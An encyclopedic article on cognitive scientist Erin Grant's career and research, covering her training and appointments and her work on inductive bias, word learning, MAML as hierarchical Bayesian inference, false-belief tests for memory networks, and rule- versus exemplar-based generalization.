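# Erin Grant's career and research in machine learning and cognitive science

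## Education and career, from Toronto to Alberta

Erin Grant is a researcher in machine learning and cognitive science who studies how people, brains and artificial neural networks learn. She works in Edmonton, where she is an assistant professor in the University of Alberta's departments of Psychology and Computing Science and a fellow of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). She trained in computer science at the University of Toronto and the University of California, Berkeley, then worked at University College London (UCL) and New York University before moving to Alberta in 2026.

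In most of her work, Grant studies how a learner gets from limited experience to sensible behavior in new situations. On her University of Alberta staff page, *Erin Grant*, she describes her aim as finding simple principles of learning and generalization that make complex abilities like vision, language and planning possible. She simulates neural networks, analyzes them mathematically, builds Bayesian models, and tests the results against behavior and brain recordings from humans and other animals. "Primarily, my interest is in explaining human cognition," she told Amii (2026). Her doctoral work focused more on using ideas from the study of people to understand machines.

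### The "dax" problem

A child hears the word "dax" while looking at a Dalmatian. The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals, since all three fit what the child has seen. Learning a new category or task from a handful of examples is called few-shot learning. More examples would help, but the child may have to decide whether a poodle is a dax before seeing any.

The child's inductive bias is whatever settles the matter other than the example itself. In her doctoral dissertation, *Cognitive analyses of machine learning systems* (2022), Grant uses the term for everything besides the data that determines how a learner behaves on cases it has not seen. This includes constraints that a designer builds in on purpose, as well as unintended side effects, such as the influence that a neural network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure can each have on its answers. Two networks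 can therefore give identical answers on every training example but different answers on a new case.

Bayesian statistics makes part of this explicit. A prior is what a learner assumes about the possible answers before seeing the data, written as probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the child starts out giving "Dalmatians" a probability of 0.2, "dogs" 0.7 and "animals" 0.1. Suppose also that one dog in four and one animal in twenty is a Dalmatian, and that the teacher picks examples at random from the things the word covers. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of seeing the example under that meaning, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. For a single Dalmatian the products are 0.2 × 1, 0.7 × 1/4 and 0.1 × 1/20, which rescale to about 53, 46 and 1 percent, so "dogs" is still plausible. After three Dalmatians in a row, the chances under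 the two wider meanings are cubed and "Dalmatians" rises to about 95 percent, though a child with a different prior would end up with different probabilities.

Experimenters can measure a brain's or neural network's representation of an input, meaning the pattern of activity that stands for that input, but they can't directly read off a list of three probabilities. If the pattern for a Dalmatian is close to the pattern for a poodle and far from the pattern for a penguin, a learner that relies on those patterns will more readily call the poodle a dax. Some of the inductive bias is therefore in the representations, and much of Grant's later work is about how they form.

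### Toronto

Grant's earliest published research was on word learning. She took a BSc in computer science at Toronto, according to *Erin Grant*, her profile at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). At Toronto, she worked with Aida Nematzadeh and Suzanne Stevenson, who built computer models of how children learn words.

In *A Computational Cognitive Model of Novel Word Generalization*, Nematzadeh, Grant and Stevenson (2015) tried to reproduce experiments by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum. Participants heard a made-up word and saw one Dalmatian, three Dalmatians, three dogs of different breeds, or three different animals. They then picked out everything else they thought the word covered. After one Dalmatian, adults tended to include other dogs but not other animals. After three Dalmatians, they included other breeds much less often. Children also tended to extend the word to dogs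 in general, but less strongly. Psychologists call this middle level, between "Dalmatian" and "animal", the basic level, and some have argued that children need a dedicated bias toward it to learn words at all.

Xu and Tenenbaum's own Bayesian model matched people's choices, but it started with the complete hierarchy of categories and similarity values taken from adults' judgments, which is a lot to assume a small child has. The Toronto model started with less. It received four features for each object, which identified the individual object, its breed, its kind of animal and its broad class. It could identify which features belonged to the same level, but it had no information that Dalmatians are dogs. It built up a word's meaning one example at a time, from the features that appeared with the word.

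The key quantity is the probability that the model gives to a feature it has never met with the word, such as "poodle" after nothing but Dalmatians:

P(unseen feature) = γ / (n + kγ)

Here n is the accumulated association between the word and the features at that level, which rises with every example, and k is the number of features the model expects at that level. The term γ sets how open the word is to new features, and grows with the square of the number of different kinds already seen at that level. Three Dalmatians raise n at the level of breeds and leave γ unchanged, so the probability of "poodle" falls. A Dalmatian, a penguin and a sheep also raise n at the level of kinds, but they increase the number of kinds from one to three. This makes γ nine times as large, so "cat" becomes more acceptable than it was after the Dalmatian alone.

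With the same settings at every level, the model still showed a small preference for the basic level after a single example, much as children do. Nematzadeh and her co-authors concluded that this pattern can come from frequencies in the input, without a built-in preference for "dogs" over "Dalmatians". The child result is more convincing than the adult one, because to get the stronger adult preference the team had to make the lower levels more open than the higher ones, and they searched for values that produced the adult pattern. They also acknowledged that the sorting of features into levels was built in, so the model still had an inductive bias, though not one for the basic level.

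They also compared the Toronto model with data from a 2012 study by Joshua Abbott, Joseph Austerweil and Thomas Griffiths. People in that study generalized readily to the basic level for seats, moderately for clothing and not at all for containers. The model reproduced this ordering once the team described clothing and containers with more groups of features than seats, a choice they made after looking at the experiment's stimuli. Griffiths later became Grant's doctoral advisor.

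Grant was second author on that paper, and its code is in her GitHub account. She led the follow-up, *The Interaction of Memory and Attention in Novel Word Generalization* (Grant, Nematzadeh and Stevenson, 2016), which addressed the finding that changing the timing of the examples can reverse the usual pattern of basic-level generalization. A calculation like the one with the three Dalmatians doesn't account for timing. The follow-up looked for an explanation in how memory and attention interact, which is also an inductive bias, though not one usually written as a prior.

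In the acknowledgments of her dissertation Grant thanks Nematzadeh and Stevenson, "who made all the difference in my becoming a scientist at all".

### Berkeley

Grant received her PhD in computer science from Berkeley in 2022. Her advisor, Tom Griffiths, is a cognitive scientist with a doctorate in psychology who left Berkeley for Princeton in 2018. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists Grant among his lab's former graduate students and Nematzadeh among its former postdoctoral researchers.

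Michael I. Jordan chaired the dissertation committee, and Grant thanks him for supporting her at Berkeley as Griffiths's lab moved. The other members were Griffiths, Anca Dragan and Steven Piantadosi. Grant also thanks Sergey Levine among the members of her dissertation and qualifying exam committees. The title page does not list him, so he most likely sat on the exam committee. Levine, Chelsea Finn, Trevor Darrell and Griffiths co-wrote her 2018 paper connecting Bayesian statistics with meta-learning, in which a system uses many related tasks to learn how to learn a new one quickly. The paper became a chapter of the dissertation, which as a whole applies methods from cognitive science to neural networks.

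Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council supported Grant's doctorate, and CIFAR lists a postgraduate scholarship from the council in 2020. During her doctorate, Grant interned at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. In her dissertation, she thanks Vincent Dumoulin, Hugo Larochelle, Hanie Sedghi, Yan Wu and Tim Lillicrap for hosting her internships, but doesn't name their employers. She also thanks them for the excuse to spend summers and falls in Montréal.

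### London and New York

She went from Berkeley to UCL as a Senior Research Fellow at both the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit and the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre. The Gatsby Unit, founded in 1998, has about 50 people working on theoretical neuroscience and machine learning, according to the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*. It has been housed since 2015 in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, an experimental institute where neuroscientists study how brain circuits process information and guide behavior.

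Grant worked with Andrew Saxe, who leads a research group across the two institutes, on how neural networks learn from examples in their input and how their internal representations form. The Org's *Erin Grant*, a third-party directory entry, dates her time at UCL from September 2022 to August 2025. This is consistent with firmer evidence that she completed her dissertation in summer 2022 and was teaching in New York by fall 2025.

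Grant was an Assistant Professor and Faculty Fellow at New York University's Center for Data Science for about a year. She taught a graduate course there on probabilistic time series analysis, meaning statistical models of data that arrive in sequence. While still in New York, she wrote in her *Formal Bio* that she would move to Alberta in fall 2026.

### Alberta

The move came with two appointments from CIFAR, a research organization that connects scientists across disciplines and runs several of Canada's AI programs. On May 21, 2026, CIFAR and the Canadian government announced $24 million for 42 new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, as Davidson (2026) reported in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*. Grant was one of the new chairs. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that three-quarters of the positions went to researchers connected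 with Amii, including Richard Sutton, whose chair CIFAR renewed. The program has funding for its current chairs until at least March 2027.

She is also a CIFAR Global Scholar for 2026 to 2028, one of 15 early-career researchers in a cohort whose fields range from quantum materials to Indigenous legal traditions. She is in the Learning in Machines & Brains program. Grant told Amii that university departments and traditional funders can have trouble judging work like hers, because "the whole impact is not seen by any one discipline". She hopes the program will bring her more collaborators in neuroscience, who could help her check where the solutions she finds in neural networks resemble those that brains use and where they differ. Because she says she mainly wants to explain human cognition, this comparison is the most important test of her work, and simulations cannot provide it.

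At Alberta she can supervise graduate students through Psychology, Computing Science or the university's Neuroscience and Mental Health Institute. She is due to teach an undergraduate course on the mathematical foundations of machine learning in the winter term of 2027.

### Recognition and service

In 2025 The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, named Grant one of its Rising Stars of Neuroscience. Its senior editors chose 25 people from more than 100 nominations. Postdoctoral researchers and scientists who had opened their own labs within the past five years were eligible. The editors judged candidates on research, mentoring and community-building, with names, genders and races masked.

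Her entry discusses her community-building at length. Jasper van den Bosch, a research fellow at the University of Leeds, praises her leadership in two projects. One is Re-Align, a series of workshops on representational alignment at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. Re-Align brings together people from machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science to work out how to compare the internal representations of different systems, such as a brain and a neural network shown the same pictures. Such comparisons are harder to interpret than they look, a problem Grant has also studied in her research.

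The other project is a proceedings track for the Conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience, which lets researchers publish full papers through the conference. Grant served on the technical program committee for the 2025 meeting in Amsterdam, when the track was new. She was also a diversity, equity and inclusion chair for ICLR in 2024 and 2025, and has co-organized events on analytical connectionism, the mathematical study of neural networks as models of the mind. She is on the board of directors of Women in Machine Learning, a nonprofit that runs workshops, seminars and networking events to bring more women into the field.

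## Meta-learning as Bayesian inference, with Finn, Levine, Darrell and Griffiths

The "dax" example did not explain where the child's prior came from. One possible source is earlier learning, since a child who knows a hundred words has some evidence of what words usually refer to. Grant's 2018 paper on meta-learning, of which she was first author, uses this idea to reinterpret model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), an algorithm that two of her co-authors, Finn and Levine, had published with Pieter Abbeel the year before.

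### How MAML works

A network that starts from random weights usually needs many examples to learn a task. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced a method for finding starting weights from which a network can learn a task in one or a few training steps. The method works with any model that learns by gradient descent, the standard procedure of repeatedly moving the weights in the direction that most reduces the error.

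MAML has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop takes one task, such as telling five kinds of animal apart, and a few labelled examples of it. It copies the shared starting weights θ and takes a step that reduces the error on those examples:

φⱼ = θ − α ∇Lⱼ(θ)

Here Lⱼ(θ) is the error on the few examples from task j, ∇Lⱼ(θ) is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α is the step size. The result, φⱼ, is a set of weights adapted to task j.

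The outer loop then measures the error of φⱼ on different examples from the same task, written L′ⱼ. It does this for a batch of tasks and changes the starting weights to reduce the total, with its own step size β:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σⱼ L′ⱼ(φⱼ)

Substituting the inner step into the outer one gives the objective:

minimize over θ: Σⱼ L′ⱼ(θ − α ∇Lⱼ(θ))

The objective evaluates the weights after the inner step, so θ itself can perform badly on every task as long as one step on each task produces weights that perform well.

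Finn and colleagues showed the difference this makes with sine waves, where each task was a wave with its own height and horizontal shift. A network trained on all the waves at once had received contradictory answers for the same input and adapted poorly to a new wave. The MAML network adapted from five points, and even when they were all in one half of the range, it filled in the other half correctly. Its starting weights contained an inductive bias toward wave shapes, acquired from other tasks.

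### The Bayesian reading

Statisticians had long used hierarchical Bayesian models to share information between tasks. In these models, each task has its own parameters φⱼ, and a shared prior with settings θ describes which parameters are likely. The model learns θ from all the tasks together, so data from one task affects another only through the prior.

To judge a candidate θ, the statistician asks how probable it makes the data from all the tasks:

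p(X | θ) = Πⱼ ∫ p(xⱼ | φⱼ) p(φⱼ | θ) dφⱼ

This quantity is the marginal likelihood. For each task, the integral averages the probability of the data over all settings of φⱼ, weighted by the prior, and the product combines the tasks. Choosing the θ that maximizes the marginal likelihood is known as empirical Bayes, because the data determine the prior. For a neural network, the integral runs over thousands of weights, and computing it exactly is infeasible.

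Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, replaced the integral with a single estimate of each task's parameters, the one that gradient descent reaches after a few steps from θ. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log p(X | θ) ≈ Σⱼ −log p(x′ⱼ | φ̂ⱼ)

Here φ̂ⱼ is the estimate from the few examples and x′ⱼ denotes the task's other examples. The usual error measures for neural networks are negative log-probabilities, apart from constants, so this expression is MAML's objective with one inner step.

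The prior p(φⱼ | θ) no longer appears in the formula, but it still has an influence because the small number of steps keeps φ̂ⱼ close to θ.

### Why stopping early acts as a prior

A model with a single weight φ, which predicts y as φ times x, shows the effect. Suppose it has one observation, x = 1 and y = 10, a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1. Each step of gradient descent on half the squared error adds 0.1 × (10 − φ) to the weight, closing a tenth of the remaining gap to 10. The weight is 1 after one step and about 4.10 after five. With unlimited steps it would approach 10, which fits the observation perfectly.

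A Bayesian statistician could instead assume that the observation has noise with variance 1 and that the weight has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior centred on 0 with variance v. The most probable weight is then 10 × v / (v + 1). This is 1 when v is 0.111 and 4.10 when v is 0.694, the same values gradient descent reached after one and five steps.

An appendix to Grant's dissertation gives the general rule, based on a 1996 result by Reginaldo Santos:

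v = (1/λ) × [(1 − ηλ)⁻ᵏ − 1]

In this formula, k is the number of steps, η is the step size, and λ (here x² = 1) measures how strongly the inputs constrain the weight. Fewer steps mean a tighter prior. After 20 steps, the variance is about 7.2 and the estimate is about 8.8, so the starting weight has little influence.

A model with many weights has a separate λ for each direction in which the weights can move, and the implied prior is loosest where the inputs vary most. This prior depends on the task's inputs and on the training settings, whereas a textbook prior is fixed before any data arrive.

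The equivalence is exact for linear regression with squared error, where any number of small enough gradient steps gives the most probable weights under some Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights. But MAML still uses one estimate, while a full Bayesian calculation would average over all the possibilities. In a nonlinear network, the equivalence is only an interpretation. Grant and her co-authors treat the weights at the stopping point as the peak of an implicit distribution, but they have no general formula for the prior behind it. The Gaussian result holds approximately if the error surface near a good solution is roughly bowl-shaped.

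### The Laplace variant

In the one-weight example, the full Bayesian answer after one step is a bell curve centred on 1 with a variance of 0.1. MAML keeps the 1 and discards the variance, which matters when a few examples leave many settings of the weights plausible. Grant and colleagues proposed to recover some of this information with the Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian at the estimate and uses its volume in place of the integral. Besides a term for the prior, this adds a curvature term to the objective for each task:

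½ log det Hⱼ

Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives at the estimate, and its determinant is large when small changes to the weights quickly make the fit worse. The extra term therefore favors starting weights that lead to broad solutions, where many nearby settings fit the task about equally well. The exact matrix is too large to compute for a neural network, so the team used an approximation that handles each layer separately. They called the method LLAMA (Lightweight Laplace Approximation for Meta-Adaptation), which is unrelated to Meta's later language models.

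They tested LLAMA on miniImageNet, then a standard benchmark for few-shot learning. The network received one labelled image from each of five unfamiliar classes and sorted new images among them, so guessing would score 20%. Over 600 test episodes, LLAMA reached 49.40% with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.83 points, compared with 48.70% ± 1.84 for MAML. The 0.70-point gain is much smaller than either margin of error and could easily be chance. LLAMA took nine hours to train, compared with five for MAML.

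The experiment was a weak test of the theory because the team used cross-validation to choose a weight of one millionth for the curvature term, while the derivation gives one half. Larger networks were already scoring higher in 2018, and the experiment's figures are now only of historical interest, though the derivation has stayed relevant longer than the method.

### A prior that grows as tasks change

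MAML's starting weights can be treated as the center of a prior, but one prior may not suit every task. In *Reconciling meta-learning and continual learning with online mixtures of tasks*, Jerfel, Grant and colleagues (2018) therefore kept several sets of starting weights. Ghassen Jerfel and Grant contributed equally to the paper, which became another chapter of her dissertation. For each new task, their algorithm adapts from every set and compares how well the results explain the task's examples. It then applies MAML's outer update to each set in proportion to how well that set did relative to the others.

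The number of sets can grow during training. The algorithm uses the Chinese restaurant process, under which a task joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant. If the constant is 1 and there have been nine earlier tasks, the chance of a new group is one in ten before the algorithm considers the examples. That chance rises if the examples fit all the existing groups poorly. In practice, the network's errors were far smaller than these counting terms, which kept growing as tasks accumulated. The standard rule would therefore have stopped creating groups after a handful of iterations, so the team counted only recent tasks and tuned how much the counts mattered.

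They tested the growing mixture on miniImageNet pictures with a blur filter, then a "night" filter, then a pencil-drawing filter, without indicating when the filter changed. By the end of training, its accuracy on the first two filters had fallen by an average of 1.12%, compared with 7.89% to 8.83% for four other methods. However, the other methods did better on each filter while training on it, and three of them were not designed for tasks that change over time.

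### Learning concepts from a few positive examples

In a 2019 study with Joshua Peterson and Griffiths, also a dissertation chapter, Grant returned to the "dax" problem. In most few-shot benchmarks, a network chooses between classes, so every example of one class is also a counterexample to the others. A child who hears "dax" gets no counterexamples, and the possible meanings overlap.

The team recruited 900 people online. In each of eight trials, a participant saw five images of one concept, then picked other members of it from 24 images. The concept could be narrow (black currants), intermediate (currants) or broad (fruit). When the examples were narrow, people picked mainly close matches, and they accepted more distant ones as the examples became more varied.

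The researchers then trained an image network with MAML. The inner loop used only positive examples, while the outer loop also tested the network on counterexamples, so the network could learn from other concepts how far to extend a new one. One version was trained on concepts at every level of the ImageNet category hierarchy and another only on the most specific categories, but neither was given the hierarchy itself.

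Grant reports that the first version, like people, generalized more widely when the examples were more varied. The second responded the same way whatever the examples were. Since both used the same algorithm, the difference came from the concepts they were trained on. The match with people was still imperfect, because the first version extended the concept to the broad category too readily when given only narrow examples. The team also rescaled the network's probabilities within each condition, so the comparison covers the relative pattern of choices, not how often the network would accept an image.

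Unlike the Toronto word-learning model, which started with features already sorted into levels, this network started with pixels and learned its bias from training. This shows that such a bias can be learned, but not that children learn theirs in the same way.

### Later findings on why MAML works

The Bayesian account describes how the weights stay near their starting point, but not which weights need to move. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu, Raghu and colleagues tested which ones do by freezing parts of a MAML-trained network while it adapted to new tasks. Freezing everything except the final layer lowered miniImageNet accuracy only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The representations in the earlier layers also barely changed during adaptation. Raghu and colleagues concluded that MAML mostly finds features reusable across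 tasks, and that little rapid learning happens inside the network.

They then built a simpler algorithm, ANIL, which adapts only the final layer during both training and testing. It roughly matched MAML on their benchmarks. ANIL is somewhat closer than MAML to the case that Grant and her co-authors solved exactly, because a final layer on top of fixed features is close to a linear model. It still differs from that case because image classifiers do not normally use squared error.

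Reuse may work less well when the new tasks are unlike the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites results from BOIL, a variant of MAML that adapts the earlier layers and keeps the final one fixed. BOIL outperformed both MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset.

### The Bayesian reading in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the 2018 result. *Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning* (2025) restates it, saying that MAML implicitly uses a Gaussian prior centered on its starting weights when a quadratic curve approximates the error well. In 2025 Thomas McCoy and Griffiths argued for a stronger claim, which has proved more contentious, that MAML can transfer a chosen Bayesian prior into a neural network. They sampled artificial languages from a prior that favors simple rules, trained a network on them with MAML, and found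 that it learned new languages about as well as an explicit Bayesian learner.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*. They argue that a prior is a distribution over hypotheses, whereas MAML supplies a single starting point, and that Grant's exact result does not cover this kind of network. They also tested the trained network further, including on a language whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After 1,000 training strings, the network had a perfect score on the original measure, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings, but it predicted the end of a string correctly only up to 38 a's. The Bayesian learner had found the rule and could handle any length.

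Well and colleagues also found that the network overfitted when they trained it on a new language for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had. They take this as evidence that the network kept no meaningful prior. The worked example above suggests a different reading, because the prior's strength there depends on the number of training steps, so extra training should weaken it. Their objection about the prior's content is harder to answer, because even if the starting weights and early stopping do amount to some prior, the 2018 derivation doesn't guarantee that it is the one McCoy and Griffiths intended to transfer.

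Other recent methods make the Bayesian parts explicit. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) builds on an approach that learns a mean and a variance for the task parameters, which keeps the uncertainty that MAML's single estimate discards. *NPBoost* (2026), which cites Grant's result, describes prior-data fitted networks as a more direct approach. Their designers write the prior as a program that generates artificial tasks, then train a network on those tasks to approximate the Bayesian prediction for a new dataset.

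The same ideas now appear in research on in-context learning, where a network uses examples in its input without changing its weights. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the network's expected squared error into two parts: the distance between its prediction and the ideal Bayesian prediction, and a remainder that training cannot remove. Reducing the error over many tasks therefore means moving closer to the Bayesian prediction. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites Grant's analysis of MAML as one influence on its hierarchical Bayesian account.

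## Studying neural networks with the methods of cognitive science

Grant's work on MAML explained the algorithm by analyzing its mathematics. Much of the rest of her dissertation studies trained networks through their behavior, as psychologists study people.

Engineers often cannot tell what a change to a network's design will do until the system is in use. Grant argues that no single set of principles is likely to solve this problem, because a simple formula is unlikely to describe the product of a long training process that depends on its data. She and her co-authors also observe in *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models* (Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018) that more complex networks are often more accurate but more opaque.

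A neural network's training data are usually consistent with many solutions, and its accuracy on familiar cases does not show which one it has learned. Psychologists have long faced the same problem because they can't observe people's thinking directly. They design situations in which competing explanations predict different answers, and they build simplified models that reproduce the behavior. Grant proposes doing both with networks. Behavioral tests don't require access to a network's internals, so researchers can use them to compare systems with very different designs. But she acknowledges that each test is designed to detect one particular bias, which the researcher must first think of.

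In her dissertation, Grant was mainly concerned with making machines more reliable. She is now mainly interested in human cognition, which she studies through neural networks because, as she told Amii, "now we have systems that exhibit some of the capacities of humans". Her University of Alberta page still lists building "more robust and transparent artificial intelligence" among her aims.

### A false-belief test for networks

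Psychologists use the false-belief task to study how children develop theory of mind, the ability to reason about mental states. In one example, Sally puts milk in the pantry and leaves the kitchen. While she is out, Anne moves it to the fridge. Most three-year-olds say Sally will look in the fridge, where the milk really is. Most older children say she will look in the pantry, because they can separate her belief from what they know.

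Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017), in *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, turned the task into short written stories. They tested the End-to-End Memory Network, a 2015 system that could solve most of the tasks in bAbi, Facebook's collection of simple story questions. For each sentence i, the network stores a vector mᵢ for finding the sentence and another, cᵢ, for its content. It converts the question into a vector u and gives each sentence a weight:

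pᵢ = exp(u · mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u · mⱼ)

The weights add up to one, and a sentence gets a large weight if its mᵢ matches the question well. The network combines the weighted sum of the contents with u and picks a word as its answer, with no mechanism for keeping track of who knows what.

The team generated three kinds of training story. Some stated a belief and asked about an action, such as where Sally searched. Others described actions and asked what Sally believed. The rest described actions and asked about an action, leaving the belief unstated, as in the children's task. Each kind had a false-belief version, in which Sally did not see the move, and a true-belief version, in which she did. The team used five combinations of these stories, each with none, half or all of the beliefs false, for a total of 15 training conditions. The tests always left the belief unstated, and a network succeeded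 only if it answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

Networks trained on stories with stated beliefs passed the false-belief test but failed the true-belief test. They seemed to have learned to look for the sentence that mentions Sally and a container, which in the tests is "Sally placed the milk in the pantry". That sentence gives the right answer if Sally doesn't see the milk being moved, but the wrong answer if she does. A researcher who ran only the false-belief test could easily have concluded that these networks had theory of mind.

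Networks trained on both kinds of story, those that link actions to beliefs and those that link beliefs to actions, failed both tests. Even when the training stories had the same form as the tests and half of them involved false beliefs, median accuracy was only about 55% on each test.

The team then gave the network a separate memory for each character, containing only the sentences that character could have observed, plus one memory with the whole story. The network learned which memory to rely on for each question. Its accuracy rose in every training condition and was nearly perfect when it trained on all three kinds of story. On the false-belief test, it relied on Sally's memory. However, the researchers supplied the information about who had observed what, which a child has to work out. The result shows that separate records of what each person has seen are useful, but it doesn't explain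 how a learner could form them.

Grant also co-authored *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a dataset based on similar experiments with children. All the memory networks the team tested failed, and their accuracy fell notably when random sentences interrupted the stories. These findings come from small networks trained on artificial stories and are not evidence about current language models, whose training text probably includes many descriptions of the false-belief task.

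### Rules and exemplars

Psychologists also distinguish two ways of extending a category to new things. A rule-based learner uses as few features as the examples allow, while an exemplar-based learner compares the new item with remembered examples on all their features. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021), Ishita Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths designed a test to tell these learners apart. Dasgupta and Grant contributed equally.

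In their illustration, color alone determines the label, so green objects are "daxes" and purple objects are "feps". The learner trains in one of three conditions and then labels a green circle. The table gives the expected answers of learners with no prior preference for color or shape.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either | Either |
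| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Either |

In cue conflict, color and shape predict the label equally well, so the learner's answer shows which feature it prefers. In partial exposure, a rule-based learner ignores shape because feps come in both shapes. An exemplar-based learner gets conflicting evidence, because the green circle has the color of a dax and the shape of a fep. The team therefore measured exemplar bias by subtracting accuracy in partial exposure from accuracy in zero shot. They checked the measure on simple statistical models. A linear classifier, which is rule-based by design, scored zero. Similarity-based models scored high, and small neural networks scored in between.

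They then applied the test to movie reviews. The network had to classify reviews as positive or negative, and the irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". When no training review contained the word, the network correctly classified 84% of the test reviews, all of which contained it. When half the training reviews with the opposite sentiment contained "film", accuracy fell to 30.1%, well below chance. Some of this drop probably reflects a preference for the word itself, because in cue conflict the network relied on "film" much more than on sentiment.

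The team dealt with this problem better in the experiment with faces. They trained image networks of various sizes on six pairs of attributes from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Partial exposure was never significantly better than zero shot, and a drop remained after the team adjusted for which attribute was easier to learn.

One case involved blond men, who are rare in CelebA. Networks trained to recognize men on photographs that included no blond people correctly classified 75.1% of blond men. When the training set also included blond women, the figure fell to 60.2%, though the number of training images was the same.

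Training on more hair colors made the networks worse because every blond person in the wider range of examples was a woman, which made hair color a clue to the label. The clue was unnecessary, since a rule that worked on the other examples would also have classified the blond women correctly. The networks relied on it anyway, and it was misleading for blond men. Adding varied data to make a network more robust can therefore make it worse on combinations that are still missing.

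The team argued that this is more than ordinary sensitivity to correlations, because networks did much better with other training sets that had the same correlation between the two features. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, with balanced classes as in the study, any other training set with that correlation must include some examples of the tested combination, while partial exposure includes none.

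A simple rule can fail where real exceptions are common, so rule-based learning is not always better. The study does not establish what makes a network exemplar-based. Larger networks had more exemplar bias in a simple two-dimensional task, but size made no difference with the faces.

### A simpler model of a family of networks

In *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022) built a simpler model to stand in for a family of networks, so that they could look for biases without choosing them in advance. Networks in a family share an architecture and training procedure but start from different random weights.

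The stand-in is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel specifies how similar a function's values should be at two inputs. The more slowly this similarity fades as the inputs get farther apart, the more probable smooth functions are compared with ones that change quickly.

The researchers train many networks from the family and record their predictions on inputs that were not in the training data. They then choose the kernel settings θ that make those predictions most probable:

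maximize over θ: Πᵣ,ₛ p(gᵣ(Xₛ) | Xₛ, θ)

Here gᵣ(Xₛ) stands for the predictions of network r on the inputs Xₛ from dataset s. The formula does not include the correct answers, so the kernel describes how the networks behave whether they are right or wrong. This applies the empirical Bayes method from Grant's work on meta-learning to the networks' predictions.

The team first checked that the method could recover known facts. Networks with rectified linear units, a common type of artificial neuron, learn low frequencies before high ones. Kernels fitted during training accordingly contained only low frequencies at first and a wider range later. Before any training, the outputs of very deep networks can also change sharply between nearby inputs. The fitted kernels showed this at 256 layers for rectified linear units and at 512 for units based on sine waves.

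The team then tried to predict which networks would generalize well. They fitted one kernel to the training data and another to the networks' predictions on separate validation data. Each kernel had a lengthscale for every input feature, roughly how far the feature must change before the output changes much. If the two sets of lengthscales match, the networks' predictions vary with each feature much as the outputs in the training data do.

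In a first test on standard regression datasets, closer matches correlated with a smaller gap between test error and training error. The correlations ranged from −0.53 to −0.86, depending on the type of network and how long it trained. A larger test compared 32 network designs on each dataset, which is closer to the choice an engineer faces. After the team excluded datasets on which the match hardly varied between designs, the relationship was in the expected direction on five of seven datasets.

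This is a moderately good predictor, but the larger test required 50 trained networks for each design. An engineer with that many networks and labelled validation data could measure their errors directly. The method is more useful for describing what a family of networks has in common, though so far only for feed-forward networks on regression tasks. A simplified stand-in for a network can also match it on familiar data but differ systematically on unfamiliar data, where inductive bias matters most. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, a blog post by another researcher, describes this general risk based on experiments with other simplified models.

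### Are Bayesian models and neural networks rivals?

If a Bayesian model can describe a neural network, the two may also be compatible explanations of the mind. Griffiths, Jian-Qiao Zhu, Grant and McCoy argued this in 2024, using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and representations the system uses, and the implementation level covers its physical parts. Marr's example was bird flight, which nobody could understand by studying only feathers, without aerodynamics. The four researchers place Bayesian models at the computational level and neural networks at the other two, so both could correctly explain the same behavior.

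This requires that networks can behave as if they had the priors in Bayesian models, including priors that modelers write as grammars or programs. The group's evidence included Grant's analysis of MAML and McCoy and Griffiths's language-learning network from *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023). The second is now less secure as evidence because of a dispute over whether the network acquired the intended prior.

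The group also used Bayesian reasoning to explain AI systems. If a language model combines the question with prior expectations about which text is likely, it should do better when the right answer is common in text, even on tasks with only one right answer. GPT-4, then a leading model, counted letters correctly more often when the answer was 30 than when it was 29, and 30 appears over four times as often in natural text.

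The main objection to such explanations comes from an older paper, *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), by Matt Jones and Bradley Love. It criticizes Bayesian work that tries to explain behavior from rational principles alone. Jones and Love compare such work to behaviorism, which also set aside the mechanisms inside the mind. A group of Bayesian modelers including Oaksford and Tenenbaum replied that this "fundamentalism" did not exist, because their field was already deeply concerned with algorithms, representations and neural circuits.

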